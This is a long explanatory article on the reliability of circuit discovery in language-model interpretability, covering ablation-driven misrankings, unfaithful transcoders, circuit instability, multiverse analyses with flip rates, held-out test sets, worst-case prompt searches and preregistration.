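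In another test, the search used only prompts that mention a man and a woman, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the first person. A circuit can solve these prompts by using the first name, or by using the second name and choosing the opposite gender. The follow-up ran the search 100 times, kept the 77 circuits that did well, and tested them on prompts with two names of the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it almost none, so they probably relied on the second name. The follow-up used zero ablation in the search because it usually gave smaller circuits, though its author later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful.

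### Restoring the missing signals

To test whether context distortion causes misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment. Some pairs contained two discovered circuits, and others contained a discovered circuit and the handmade or known one. In every pair, Q differed by at least 0.5 points, and the KL score was better for the worse circuit on both the validation and held-out prompts. Half of the pairs came from resample ablation, and a quarter each came from mean and zero ablation.

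The experiment gave each circuit back some of the signals that ablation had replaced:

1. Run the intact model on each prompt and store its signals.
2. Group the connections that at least one of the two circuits leaves out by the component that receives them.
3. Choose a random set of these groups. Wherever a circuit leaves out a connection in the set, supply the stored signal instead of the ablated one.
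4. Score both circuits again on the validation prompts. If the better circuit now wins, repeat the test on the held-out prompts with the same set of connections.

Geng and colleagues tried ten sets at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%, for up to 50 attempts per pair. They counted a case as repaired if at least one set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts.

| Share of groups restored | Repaired on validation prompts | Repaired on held-out prompts too |
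|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 92 |
| 40% | 88 | 87 |
| 20% | 84 | 82 |
| 10% | 76 | 66 |
| 5% | 72 | 60 |
| Any level | – | 96 |

Restoration corrected 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 from resample ablation. At the 5% level, the median repair restored the inputs of only one component, with 17 connections in total. The circuits stayed the same, so the changes in ranking must have come from the restored signals.

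The held-out check makes it unlikely that the repairs merely fit the validation prompts, but it doesn't rule out that many arbitrary changes to the signals would also have reversed the ranking. The scores of two similar circuits may be so close that almost any change would reverse them, and the reversal would tend to recur on new prompts because the same connections would be altered. If each of the 50 attempts had an independent 5% chance of reversing the ranking, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded.

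To separate these explanations, researchers could take pairs that the score ranks correctly, restore signals in the same way, and count how often the worse circuit then scores higher. If this rarely happened, the 96 repairs would be strong evidence that intact signals specifically favour the better circuit. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls or test whether the location of the restored signals mattered.

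In the resampling cases, F and Q both come from circuits running with signals from other prompts, so the context is distorted in the same way for both. This distortion can explain why F and Q disagree only if it affects probabilities and answers differently, for example by making a circuit less confident without changing its choices. The explanation is more direct for mean and zero ablation, because F and Q then come from circuits running in different contexts.

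Geng and colleagues say restoration should be used for diagnosis, not as a new score. The restored signals may contain information the circuit could not have computed itself. Restoring every missing signal would make any circuit match the model perfectly, even one with no edges.

### Replacement models that compute differently

So far, both circuits in a pair have consisted of the model's own components. Some researchers instead replace parts of the model with simpler substitutes and look for circuits in the replacement. A transcoder, for example, replaces an MLP layer. It consists of many units called features, and researchers train it to reproduce the layer's output while keeping only a few features active at a time. A transcoder can meet both training goals while computing the output differently from the original layer.

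Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example of this. The original model computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the model has two units for each input, one for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder that Olah trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units.

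Olah then made one particular input appear repeatedly in the training data. Its first three values are 1 and all the others are 0. The original mechanism needs three active units to process it, one for each 1. The transcoder instead learned a feature that recognises this input and produces the whole answer at once:

amount added to each of the first three outputs = ReLU( λ · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − *b* )

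With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for instance, this is 1 for the repeated input and 0 for an input with a single 1. The transcoder's ordinary features for those three values shifted so that they stayed off for the repeated input. The output was still right, and one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. But the original model has no unit that detects the repeated input, so the transcoder had memorised something the model had not. Olah found that this happened more as the input appeared more often and as the penalty increased.

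Small changes to the input reveal the difference. In the original model, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 raises only the first output. With the memorising feature, the same change would raise all three outputs by 0.1. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted.

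Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. He warns that a transcoder could learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and that an exact Jacobian match may not be desirable in real models, where several features share the same neurons. The toy model also has only one layer. In a larger model, each transcoder must reproduce its own layer's output, which limits how far the overall computation can drift from the original.

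Cross-layer transcoders loosen this limit, because a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a hand-built model with four yes-or-no inputs. The model's first layer computes whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ, and its second layer outputs yes if both pairs differ. With a strong enough penalty on active features, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs for all 16 input combinations using eight first-layer features as a lookup table and no second-layer features.

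The penalty encouraged this shortcut. Activating another feature in the second layer adds a full extra amount to the penalty, but letting a first-layer feature also write to the second layer adds almost nothing. A circuit traced through this transcoder would show one step where the model takes two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found signs of the same tendency in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 small.

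*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared Jacobians in real language models. For one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was about 0.3, where 1 means the same pattern of responses and 0 means no relation. Almost all of this similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the original layer. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 by themselves. The 0.3 is hard to judge on its own, because Olah expects even a good transcoder to fall short of 1, and the Jacobian covers only small changes to the input.

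Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that two reasonable scores favour different replacements for a layer. They built an alternative to the transcoder by keeping only the most active of the original layer's neurons and adding a trained linear correction. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately, but the neurons kept the final predictions closer to the full model's, as measured by KL divergence.

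## How far the circuit and the conclusion move when defensible choices change

Researchers usually draw a conclusion from a circuit, for example that GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object mainly in its late layers. Another researcher could find a different circuit for the same behaviour by using different but equally defensible prompts, ablations or discovery methods. If the conclusion changes too, it depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model.

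### Edge effects that vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues used activation patching to measure the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's faster estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. Errors of this size won't remove an edge far above the cut-off, but they can easily move an edge near it in or out of the circuit. If many edges have scores near the cut-off, small errors can change much of the circuit.

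To see how much the circuit changes, Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks (with one combination missing). Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of J share 2J / (1 + J) of their edges, which is about 72% when J is 0.561.

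The average hides large differences. The table gives the overlap for each model and task, with the circuit error in brackets.

| Model | Later year | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.08) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.66 (0.80) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.69 (0.75) |

Four of the six Llama results come from circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 66% of prompts. A researcher would normally reject such circuits for their low faithfulness, so their instability matters less. The year-task results are more worrying because those circuits agreed with the model on 79% of prompts and still overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42.

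Surprisingly, circuits were more stable when Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts (an average overlap of 0.80) or generated new datasets (0.79) than when they used the bootstrap. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual edges are to sampling. But the experiments seem to differ in other ways too, since the Llama circuits' error on IOI was 0.66 to 0.69 with the bootstrap and only 0.16 to 0.18 with paraphrases.

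Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets this threshold.

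### Nearly equal error, different edges

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the search settings. The next table shows seven circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task. Except where noted, the search used resample ablation and summed each edge's scores over the prompts. The overlaps are with the 28-edge circuit, which they treat as the median of the seven. The last column follows from the overlaps and sizes.

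| Search | Edges | Circuit error | Overlap | Edges shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, mean ablation | 28 | 0.19 | 1 | 28 |
| EAP-IG | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 | 13 |
| EAP | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation by position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 14 |
| EAP-IG on internal signals | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, median score over prompts | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |

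Six of the circuits have almost the same error, but their overlap with the median circuit falls as low as 0.086. A researcher choosing among them by error would have no reason to prefer one set of edges to another.

Part of the difference is due to size. The 16-edge EAP-IG circuit lies entirely inside the 28-edge circuit, but their overlap is just 16/28, or 0.571. A 10-edge circuit could overlap with the 28-edge circuit by at most 10/28, or 0.357. But size can't explain why seven of the ten edges in the smallest circuit are missing from the median circuit.

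These circuits have at most 33 edges in a model with about a billion parameters, so their errors could also be nearly equal because none of them affects the output much. If so, an empty circuit might have an error of about 0.20 too, and the result would be weak evidence on whether different circuits can explain the behaviour equally well.

However, the circuits all draw on a small share of the model's edges. In GPT-2 small on the year task, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and a handful in more than 80%. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a low Jaccard overlap can hide a stable core of important edges, because the measure counts every edge equally.

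### A better estimator and separate templates

In June 2026, Wu and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this work, arguing that researchers can reduce much of the variation. They developed a new method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which changes how EAP-IG combines gradients. Instead of multiplying the total change in an edge's signal by an average gradient, CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step between the two prompts by the change in the signal during that step:

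edge score = sum over steps of (gradient at the step) · (change in the signal during the step)

Suppose an edge's signal rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 9. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 5 = 5. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. This is the true effect if the gradient depends only on this signal. EAP-IG overestimates the effect because it weights both gradients equally, although the signal changes by only 0.1 in the step where the gradient is 9.

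Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's underlying score ranks edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each edge. EAP-IG's score can rank edges wrongly in this case. To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

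They ran this comparison separately for each template because they had found that different templates can activate different circuits. If a dataset mixes templates, resampling changes the mix, which can push the average edge scores towards one template's circuit or another's. Separating the templates removes this source of variation but leaves the researcher with several circuits instead of one.

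*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) supports the explanation based on templates. It found that circuits from different variants of one task can share few edges and do badly on each other's prompts. It therefore groups the prompts automatically, without using labels for the variants, and finds a circuit for each group. *Certified Circuits* (2026) works with any discovery algorithm. It runs the algorithm on random subsamples of the data to guarantee that small changes to the dataset leave the circuit unchanged, but the guarantee does not cover a change of ablation or metric.

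Wu and colleagues also consider the extreme scores on single prompts largely harmless. Such scores appear even when they search for a separate circuit on each prompt. The scores occur mostly where the full model has little preference for the right answer, so dividing by this preference exaggerates the gap. Before division, the gap tends to be smaller on these prompts than on others.

The reply shows that better estimates can make circuits more stable for a given template, but not that circuits would agree if researchers also changed the ablation, the metric and the size, as they do in practice.

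### Running every defensible specification

Psychologists faced a similar problem with statistical analyses. They have to decide which participants to exclude, how to measure the outcome and which factors to control for. With three options for each decision, there are 27 possible analyses, and publishing only one hides how much the result depends on those decisions. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed the multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all the defensible analyses and report the full range of results.

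A specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues described in 2020, shows these results in one chart. The upper part plots the results in order, and the lower part marks which choices produced each one. A reader can see whether most specifications agree and whether the exceptions share a particular choice. A small version for the IOI circuit would report all eight tests that Miller and colleagues' three choices allow.

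If each specification leads to a verbal claim rather than a number, two simple measures describe the spread. The modal share is the fraction of specifications that give the most common claim. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, give different claims. If there are N specifications and *n* of them give a particular claim, then

flip rate = 1 − [ sum over claims of *n* · (*n* − 1) ] / [ N · (N − 1) ]

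Suppose ten specifications lead to three different claims, which occur 5, 3 and 2 times. The modal share is 5/10, or 0.5, because half of the specifications support the most common claim. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different specifications, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 0.689. Two researchers who picked different specifications at random would therefore disagree more than two-thirds of the time.

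### Thousands of circuits for one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this approach to IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale took every option from a published implementation, and preregistered the study by fixing the options and the analysis plan in a public, timestamped record before the main run. The options were:

- seven discovery objectives
- 22 combinations of an ablation method and a source of corrupted signals
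- two versions of the prompts
- five random seeds, which determine the sample of prompts
- four faithfulness metrics
- three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size

This gives 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective always crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim, because in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

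The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", had a 41.1% share, and the next, "late layers, sparse", had 28.5%. These claims differ on where in the model the behaviour happens and how widely it is spread.

Some metrics had far more discarded specifications than others. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are scores that Hsia and colleagues studied in text classifiers. Here they measure the effects of removing the circuit and of running it alone, respectively.

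| Metric | Share discarded |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% |

Each of the four metrics was used in a quarter of the specifications, but comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of those that produced a claim, so it counts for more in the flip rate than the other three combined. If everyone used the same metric, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. Agreeing on any other single choice, such as the ablation method or the discovery objective, would leave it at 70% or more.

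### How much of this is circuit size

The 73.2% depends heavily on differences in circuit size. The surviving circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and 60% have exactly 10 or exactly 10,000. About four in five pairs compare circuits of different sizes, and 18% compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. The overlap in such a pair can't exceed 0.001, even if the large circuit contains every edge of the small one. This helps explain why the median overlap in the study was only 0.04.

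Size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. All the circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same claim, which the counts show must be "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 specifications behind that claim. A circuit with 10,000 edges contains 31% of the model's edges, far more than the 1–2% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. Few researchers would offer it as an explanation of IOI, so two experts are unlikely to disagree because one chose a circuit that large and the other chose a much smaller one.

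When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the claim, leaving just the layers, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is still above the preregistered limit of 20%, but much lower than the headline figure.

The results for each size show that 27% is not typical either. The table uses the original claims, which include size, but this makes little difference when size is fixed (27.5% instead of 27.1%). The last column gives the flip rate for random circuits with the same number of edges.

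| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The two largest sizes lower the average, because circuits that large always lead to the same claim, even when they are random. Without those two sizes, the flip rate at equal size would be about 45%. At 200 to 500 edges, roughly the range that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, it is 43% to 51%. So for circuits of realistic size, the conclusion about layers changes more than 27% of the time, but much less than 73%.

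Discovered circuits had a lower flip rate overall than random circuits of equal size (27.5% compared with 42.3%), so the search does find something about the model. But this advantage comes entirely from circuits with 200 edges or fewer. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits were more stable because they spread evenly over the model and nearly always give the same claim, which shows that a stable claim isn't necessarily right.

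These figures also come from one model, one task and one author. Mahale, an independent researcher, has built a toolkit for auditing circuits and so has a stake in the subject. A replication on Pythia-160M is planned but had not begun when the study appeared in August 2026. The flip rate also depends on how the program words its claims, although it stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between the size classes were changed. The rate could be higher or lower in larger models because they have more layers and components.

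### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that different circuits can perform the same function, and that discovery methods pick from a set of interchangeable ones. If so, "early layers" and "late layers" might describe two members of this set rather than competing accounts of the model.

Mahale responds that the circuits do not behave alike. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, and a standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for it:

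kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits answered similar shares of the prompts correctly, but their agreement on which ones was barely above chance. Kappa was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Kappa can be zero even when two circuits both do the task well, so this conclusion does not follow. Suppose each circuit gets 95% of prompts right and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5% of prompts, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Both circuits could still contain the main mechanism and make different errors on prompts where the model's own preference is weak. Mahale's most accurate circuits resemble this example, with 95% accuracy, 92% agreement and a kappa below 0.05.

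*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the same pattern for circuits that copy words from different frequency ranges, which it treats as interchangeable. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits gave the same verdict on 78–93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same range and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different ranges. On another sample from the same range, the circuits kept 99–102% of their accuracy. A low kappa therefore can't show whether circuits are interchangeable or use different mechanisms.

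Mahale's least accurate circuits are right on 51% of prompts. If the test only measures which of the two names the circuit favours, this is no better than guessing. Such circuits don't explain IOI, so they can't be interchangeable explanations of it. Kappa also requires that both circuits answer the same prompts. Mahale's five seeds select different prompts, and if the calculation compared answers to different prompts, kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were.

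Kappa therefore does not resolve the objection, but the claims are unreliable even if the objection is correct. If two interchangeable circuits lead one researcher to write "early layers" and another to write "late layers", neither statement reliably describes how the model works.

### A rule for accepting a claim

Mahale's motive is regulatory. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful evidence for this only if a second analyst with the same system and tools would reach a compatible conclusion. The proposed rule is to accept a claim only if

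modal share ≥ 1 − tolerance

The study considers tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so even at the loosest, at least 80% of specifications would have to agree. The provider would first list the defensible options, with a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. It would also report the flip rate and the share of specifications discarded for each option. The IOI claims fail at every tolerance, since the most common version accounts for 41% of specifications. Even for the simplest claim, which has two possible versions, that share is only 73%.

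With this rule, a regulator doesn't need to decide which ablation or metric is best, but the provider can influence the result by choosing which specifications to include. In the example with ten specifications, adding 15 minor variants that all give the most common claim would raise its share from 5/10 to 20/25, or 80%, and the claim would pass. Requiring a source for each option limits this, but published methods include many close variants. Someone other than the provider should therefore set the list, or at least check it for near-duplicates.

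The rule also excludes specifications that produce no claim. Counting them would reduce the IOI study's modal share to 3,107 out of 15,840, or 20%. Agreement among specifications also doesn't show that a claim is accurate, since random circuits with 1,000 or more edges would pass with a modal share of 100%. The rule can show that a claim depends too much on the researcher's choices, but a claim that passes still needs other evidence.

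### Reporting the stability of each edge

A single claim can hide edges that nearly all specifications share. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) therefore prunes a graph of cross-layer transcoder features with several pairs of node and edge thresholds and reports the share of pairs that keep each edge. Edges kept by every pair form the consensus circuit, other edges kept by at least half count as possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

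The choice of settings also affects the consensus, which is just the strictest circuit if each setting is stricter than the one before. Parekh therefore used some settings that keep few nodes but many edges, and others that keep many nodes but few edges. With nine such settings, the average overlap between circuits was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. These values are low partly because the settings were chosen to contrast.

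To check that the consensus features matter to the model, Parekh replaced their signals with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the other answer as replacing every feature that any setting had kept. Replacing the same number of random features moved it 20% as far. The test covered 20 prompts with short factual answers, and the settings varied only the thresholds, not the ablation or the discovery method.

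The consensus circuit usually scores lower than the best circuit from a single setting. Parekh's main score is the share of the graph's total edge weight that a circuit keeps. The best single setting, chosen afterwards for each prompt, scored higher on 44 of 50 prompts in Gemma and 14 of 20 in Llama.

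## Testing on fresh data and fixing the plan in advance

When researchers choose a circuit because it scored well on certain prompts, its score on those prompts is no longer a fair test. They can test it fairly on new prompts, and publishing a plan beforehand limits how much they can adjust the test to suit the result. Neuroscientists had the same problem when analyzing brain scans.

### Double dipping

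A functional MRI scan measures activity in roughly 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often pick out the voxels that respond to their experiment and analyse only those. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) warned against using the same data for selection and analysis, which it called double dipping. Some voxels are selected because noise pushed their measurements in the right direction, and the same noise then looks like confirmation in the analysis.

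In one example from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, people looked at pictures and judged either whether an object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on half of the data to recognise from brain activity which judgement a person was making, and tested it on the other half. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, but it did about as well on random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test half, its accuracy fell to chance. The original split had not helped because they had already used the test half to select the voxels.

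Of 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% had double dipping in at least one analysis, although Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong. Double dipping can also happen without anyone noticing. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, researchers often alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

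A circuit search selects edges much as these studies selected voxels. Scoring the circuit on the prompts used to find it is double dipping. So is scoring it on separate prompts that the researcher has already used to choose the ablation or the circuit's size.

### Three sets of prompts

The remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets before starting:

1. *Discovery set.* Run every search on these prompts to get the candidate circuits.
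2. *Selection set.* Score all the candidates on these prompts, and settle everything that is still open, such as the discovery method and the circuit's size.
3. *Test set.* Score the chosen circuit once on these prompts, and report the result whatever it is.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* splits its mixed datasets into 60% for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. In their standard setup, Seth and colleagues use 256 prompts for discovery and 256 for evaluation. Two sets are enough to test a single circuit, but a researcher who uses the second set to choose between circuits needs a third for testing.

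Suppose a researcher compares 20 circuits on 100 selection prompts. As in the earlier examples of the winner's curse, the average true score is 0.80 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. The table shows the winner's average score on each set of prompts, for circuits that are all equally good and for circuits whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03.

| Winner's average score | Equally good circuits | Circuits that differ |
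|---|---|---|
| On the selection set | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| On the test set, used once | 0.800 | 0.834 |

In the second case, the winner scores 0.093 higher than the average circuit on the selection set, but its real gain, measured on the test set, is 0.034.

Suppose the circuits are equally good, and the researcher is disappointed by a test score of 0.80. The researcher runs new searches, picks a new winner and scores it on the same 100 test prompts. If the errors are independent, the best test score averages 0.847 after five attempts and 0.875 after twenty, and the second figure is as inflated as the original selection score. A researcher who stops as soon as a test score reaches 0.85 has an 11% chance of getting there on the first attempt and a 67% chance within ten. The inflation would be smaller if the errors were correlated.

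Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow unlimited exploration of the first part of the data, as long as researchers don't reuse any of the second part for another round of exploring and confirming. When data are scarce, they suggest cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection several times, holding out a different small part of the data each time. With circuits, each repetition may find a different set of edges, so the average score describes the search procedure rather than any one circuit.

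A test set removes the luck of the draw, but not the misranking that Geng and colleagues also found on held-out prompts.

### Holding out templates and task variants

If a researcher splits the prompts at random, every template will probably appear in all three sets, so errors from the choice of templates remain. Reserving whole templates for the test set makes the test harder and usually more informative, because a circuit that depends on the wording of the discovery prompts can then fail. Holding out a variant of the task is harder still, for example by searching on active sentences and testing on passive ones.

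*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measured how often circuits transfer across such changes. It built 32 variants of four tasks, with the variants differing in complexity, syntax or subject matter, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models. It then tested each circuit on the other variants. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

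| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding, the task of tracking which object is in which box, accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. IOI did worse, and in GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs worked in both directions.

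Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A one-way failure could mean either that the more general circuit contains everything the narrower one needs, or that the two variants use different mechanisms that partly overlap.

Putting every variant into the discovery set would raise the test score, but it can hide that the variants use different mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Most of its edges each appeared in only one of the two single-task circuits, and 2% appeared in neither. It was faithful to both tasks because it combined two mechanisms,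 so it would be wrong to present it as a single mechanism. Scoring it on new prompts from the same mixture would not reveal this mistake.

### Searching for the worst prompts

An average can also hide prompts on which the circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts in three circuits identified by hand. For each task, they tested all one million pairings of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts under resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

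| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The later-year circuit did best, with the same most likely answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. The worst IOI cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Seven of the ten worst documentation cases shared one corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict that word.

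The documentation cases suggest that the corrupted prompts caused some of the damage. In the original IOI data, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the names. Here they could also differ in the object and the place, so the substituted signals carried more false information. This makes the test stricter and probably explains part of the high averages.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many prompts a worst-case claim requires. If a researcher draws 59 prompts at random, the chance that all of them fall below the true 95th percentile of divergence is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The largest of the 59 values is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives 299 prompts for the 99th percentile, and a tighter bound takes 1,049. These guarantees cover only the kind of prompt that the researcher sampled, and the IOI dataset had just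 eight objects.

Researchers can use the worst cases to repair a circuit, but those cases then belong to the discovery set. The repaired circuit needs a new search for failures on other prompts.

### What to fix before the search

Even with separate test prompts, a researcher can change the metric or the claim after seeing the test score. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers publicly record their plan first and then report any departures from it. Psychologists adopted the practice after many of their findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration reduces selection.

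A researcher can't name a circuit's edges in advance but can specify how to look for them. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) suggest this approach for machine learning in general, where the plan can state the range of settings to search or the rule for choosing among them. A plan for a circuit study could cover the following points.

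| Item | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the circuit is supposed to show, and which result would count against it |
| Prompts | The templates in each of the three sets, and the source of corrupted prompts |
| Search | The algorithms, their settings and the number of candidates |
| Ablation | Nodes or edges, the replacement value and the token positions |
| Metric | The exact formula, including the order of averaging, and the score that counts as success |
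| Size rule | For example, the smallest circuit that reaches 85% on the selection set |
| Exclusions | Which prompts, failed runs and circuits to leave out |

For the multiverse study of IOI, Mahale decided on the exclusions before seeing any circuit and also drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome, so that neither could later be presented as a surprise.

Anything outside the plan counts as exploratory. If researchers notice an unexpected head in the finished circuit and work out what it does, they can report their explanation as a new hypothesis, which then needs its own test. The plan can also let early results determine the next step, which Vaccaro accepts if the researcher writes down the rule first. For example, researchers could plan to raise the limit on circuit size from 5% to 10% of the edges if no circuit within the 5% limit reaches the required score.

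### Objections to preregistration

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is still useful when experiments are cheap, because low costs make it easier to search for a pleasing result. Vaccaro cites economists who argued the opposite in 2023 about experiments on language models that take 30 seconds and cost a dollar. Vaccaro also argues that sharing code is not enough, even though it lets anyone rerun the analysis, because the code reproduces only the final analysis and not the attempts that came before it. This point applies well to circuits, since rerunning the published search would give the published score however many other searches the researcher had tried.

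A second worry is that plans discourage exploration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments as a dialogue. The sceptic says that many good projects begin with curiosity about a model rather than a definite hypothesis, and that if preregistered papers gain prestige, supervisors will steer students towards safe predictions. The other speaker answers that exploratory work needs no registration, and that researchers should be free to relabel a study as exploratory if its results lead them to depart from the plan.

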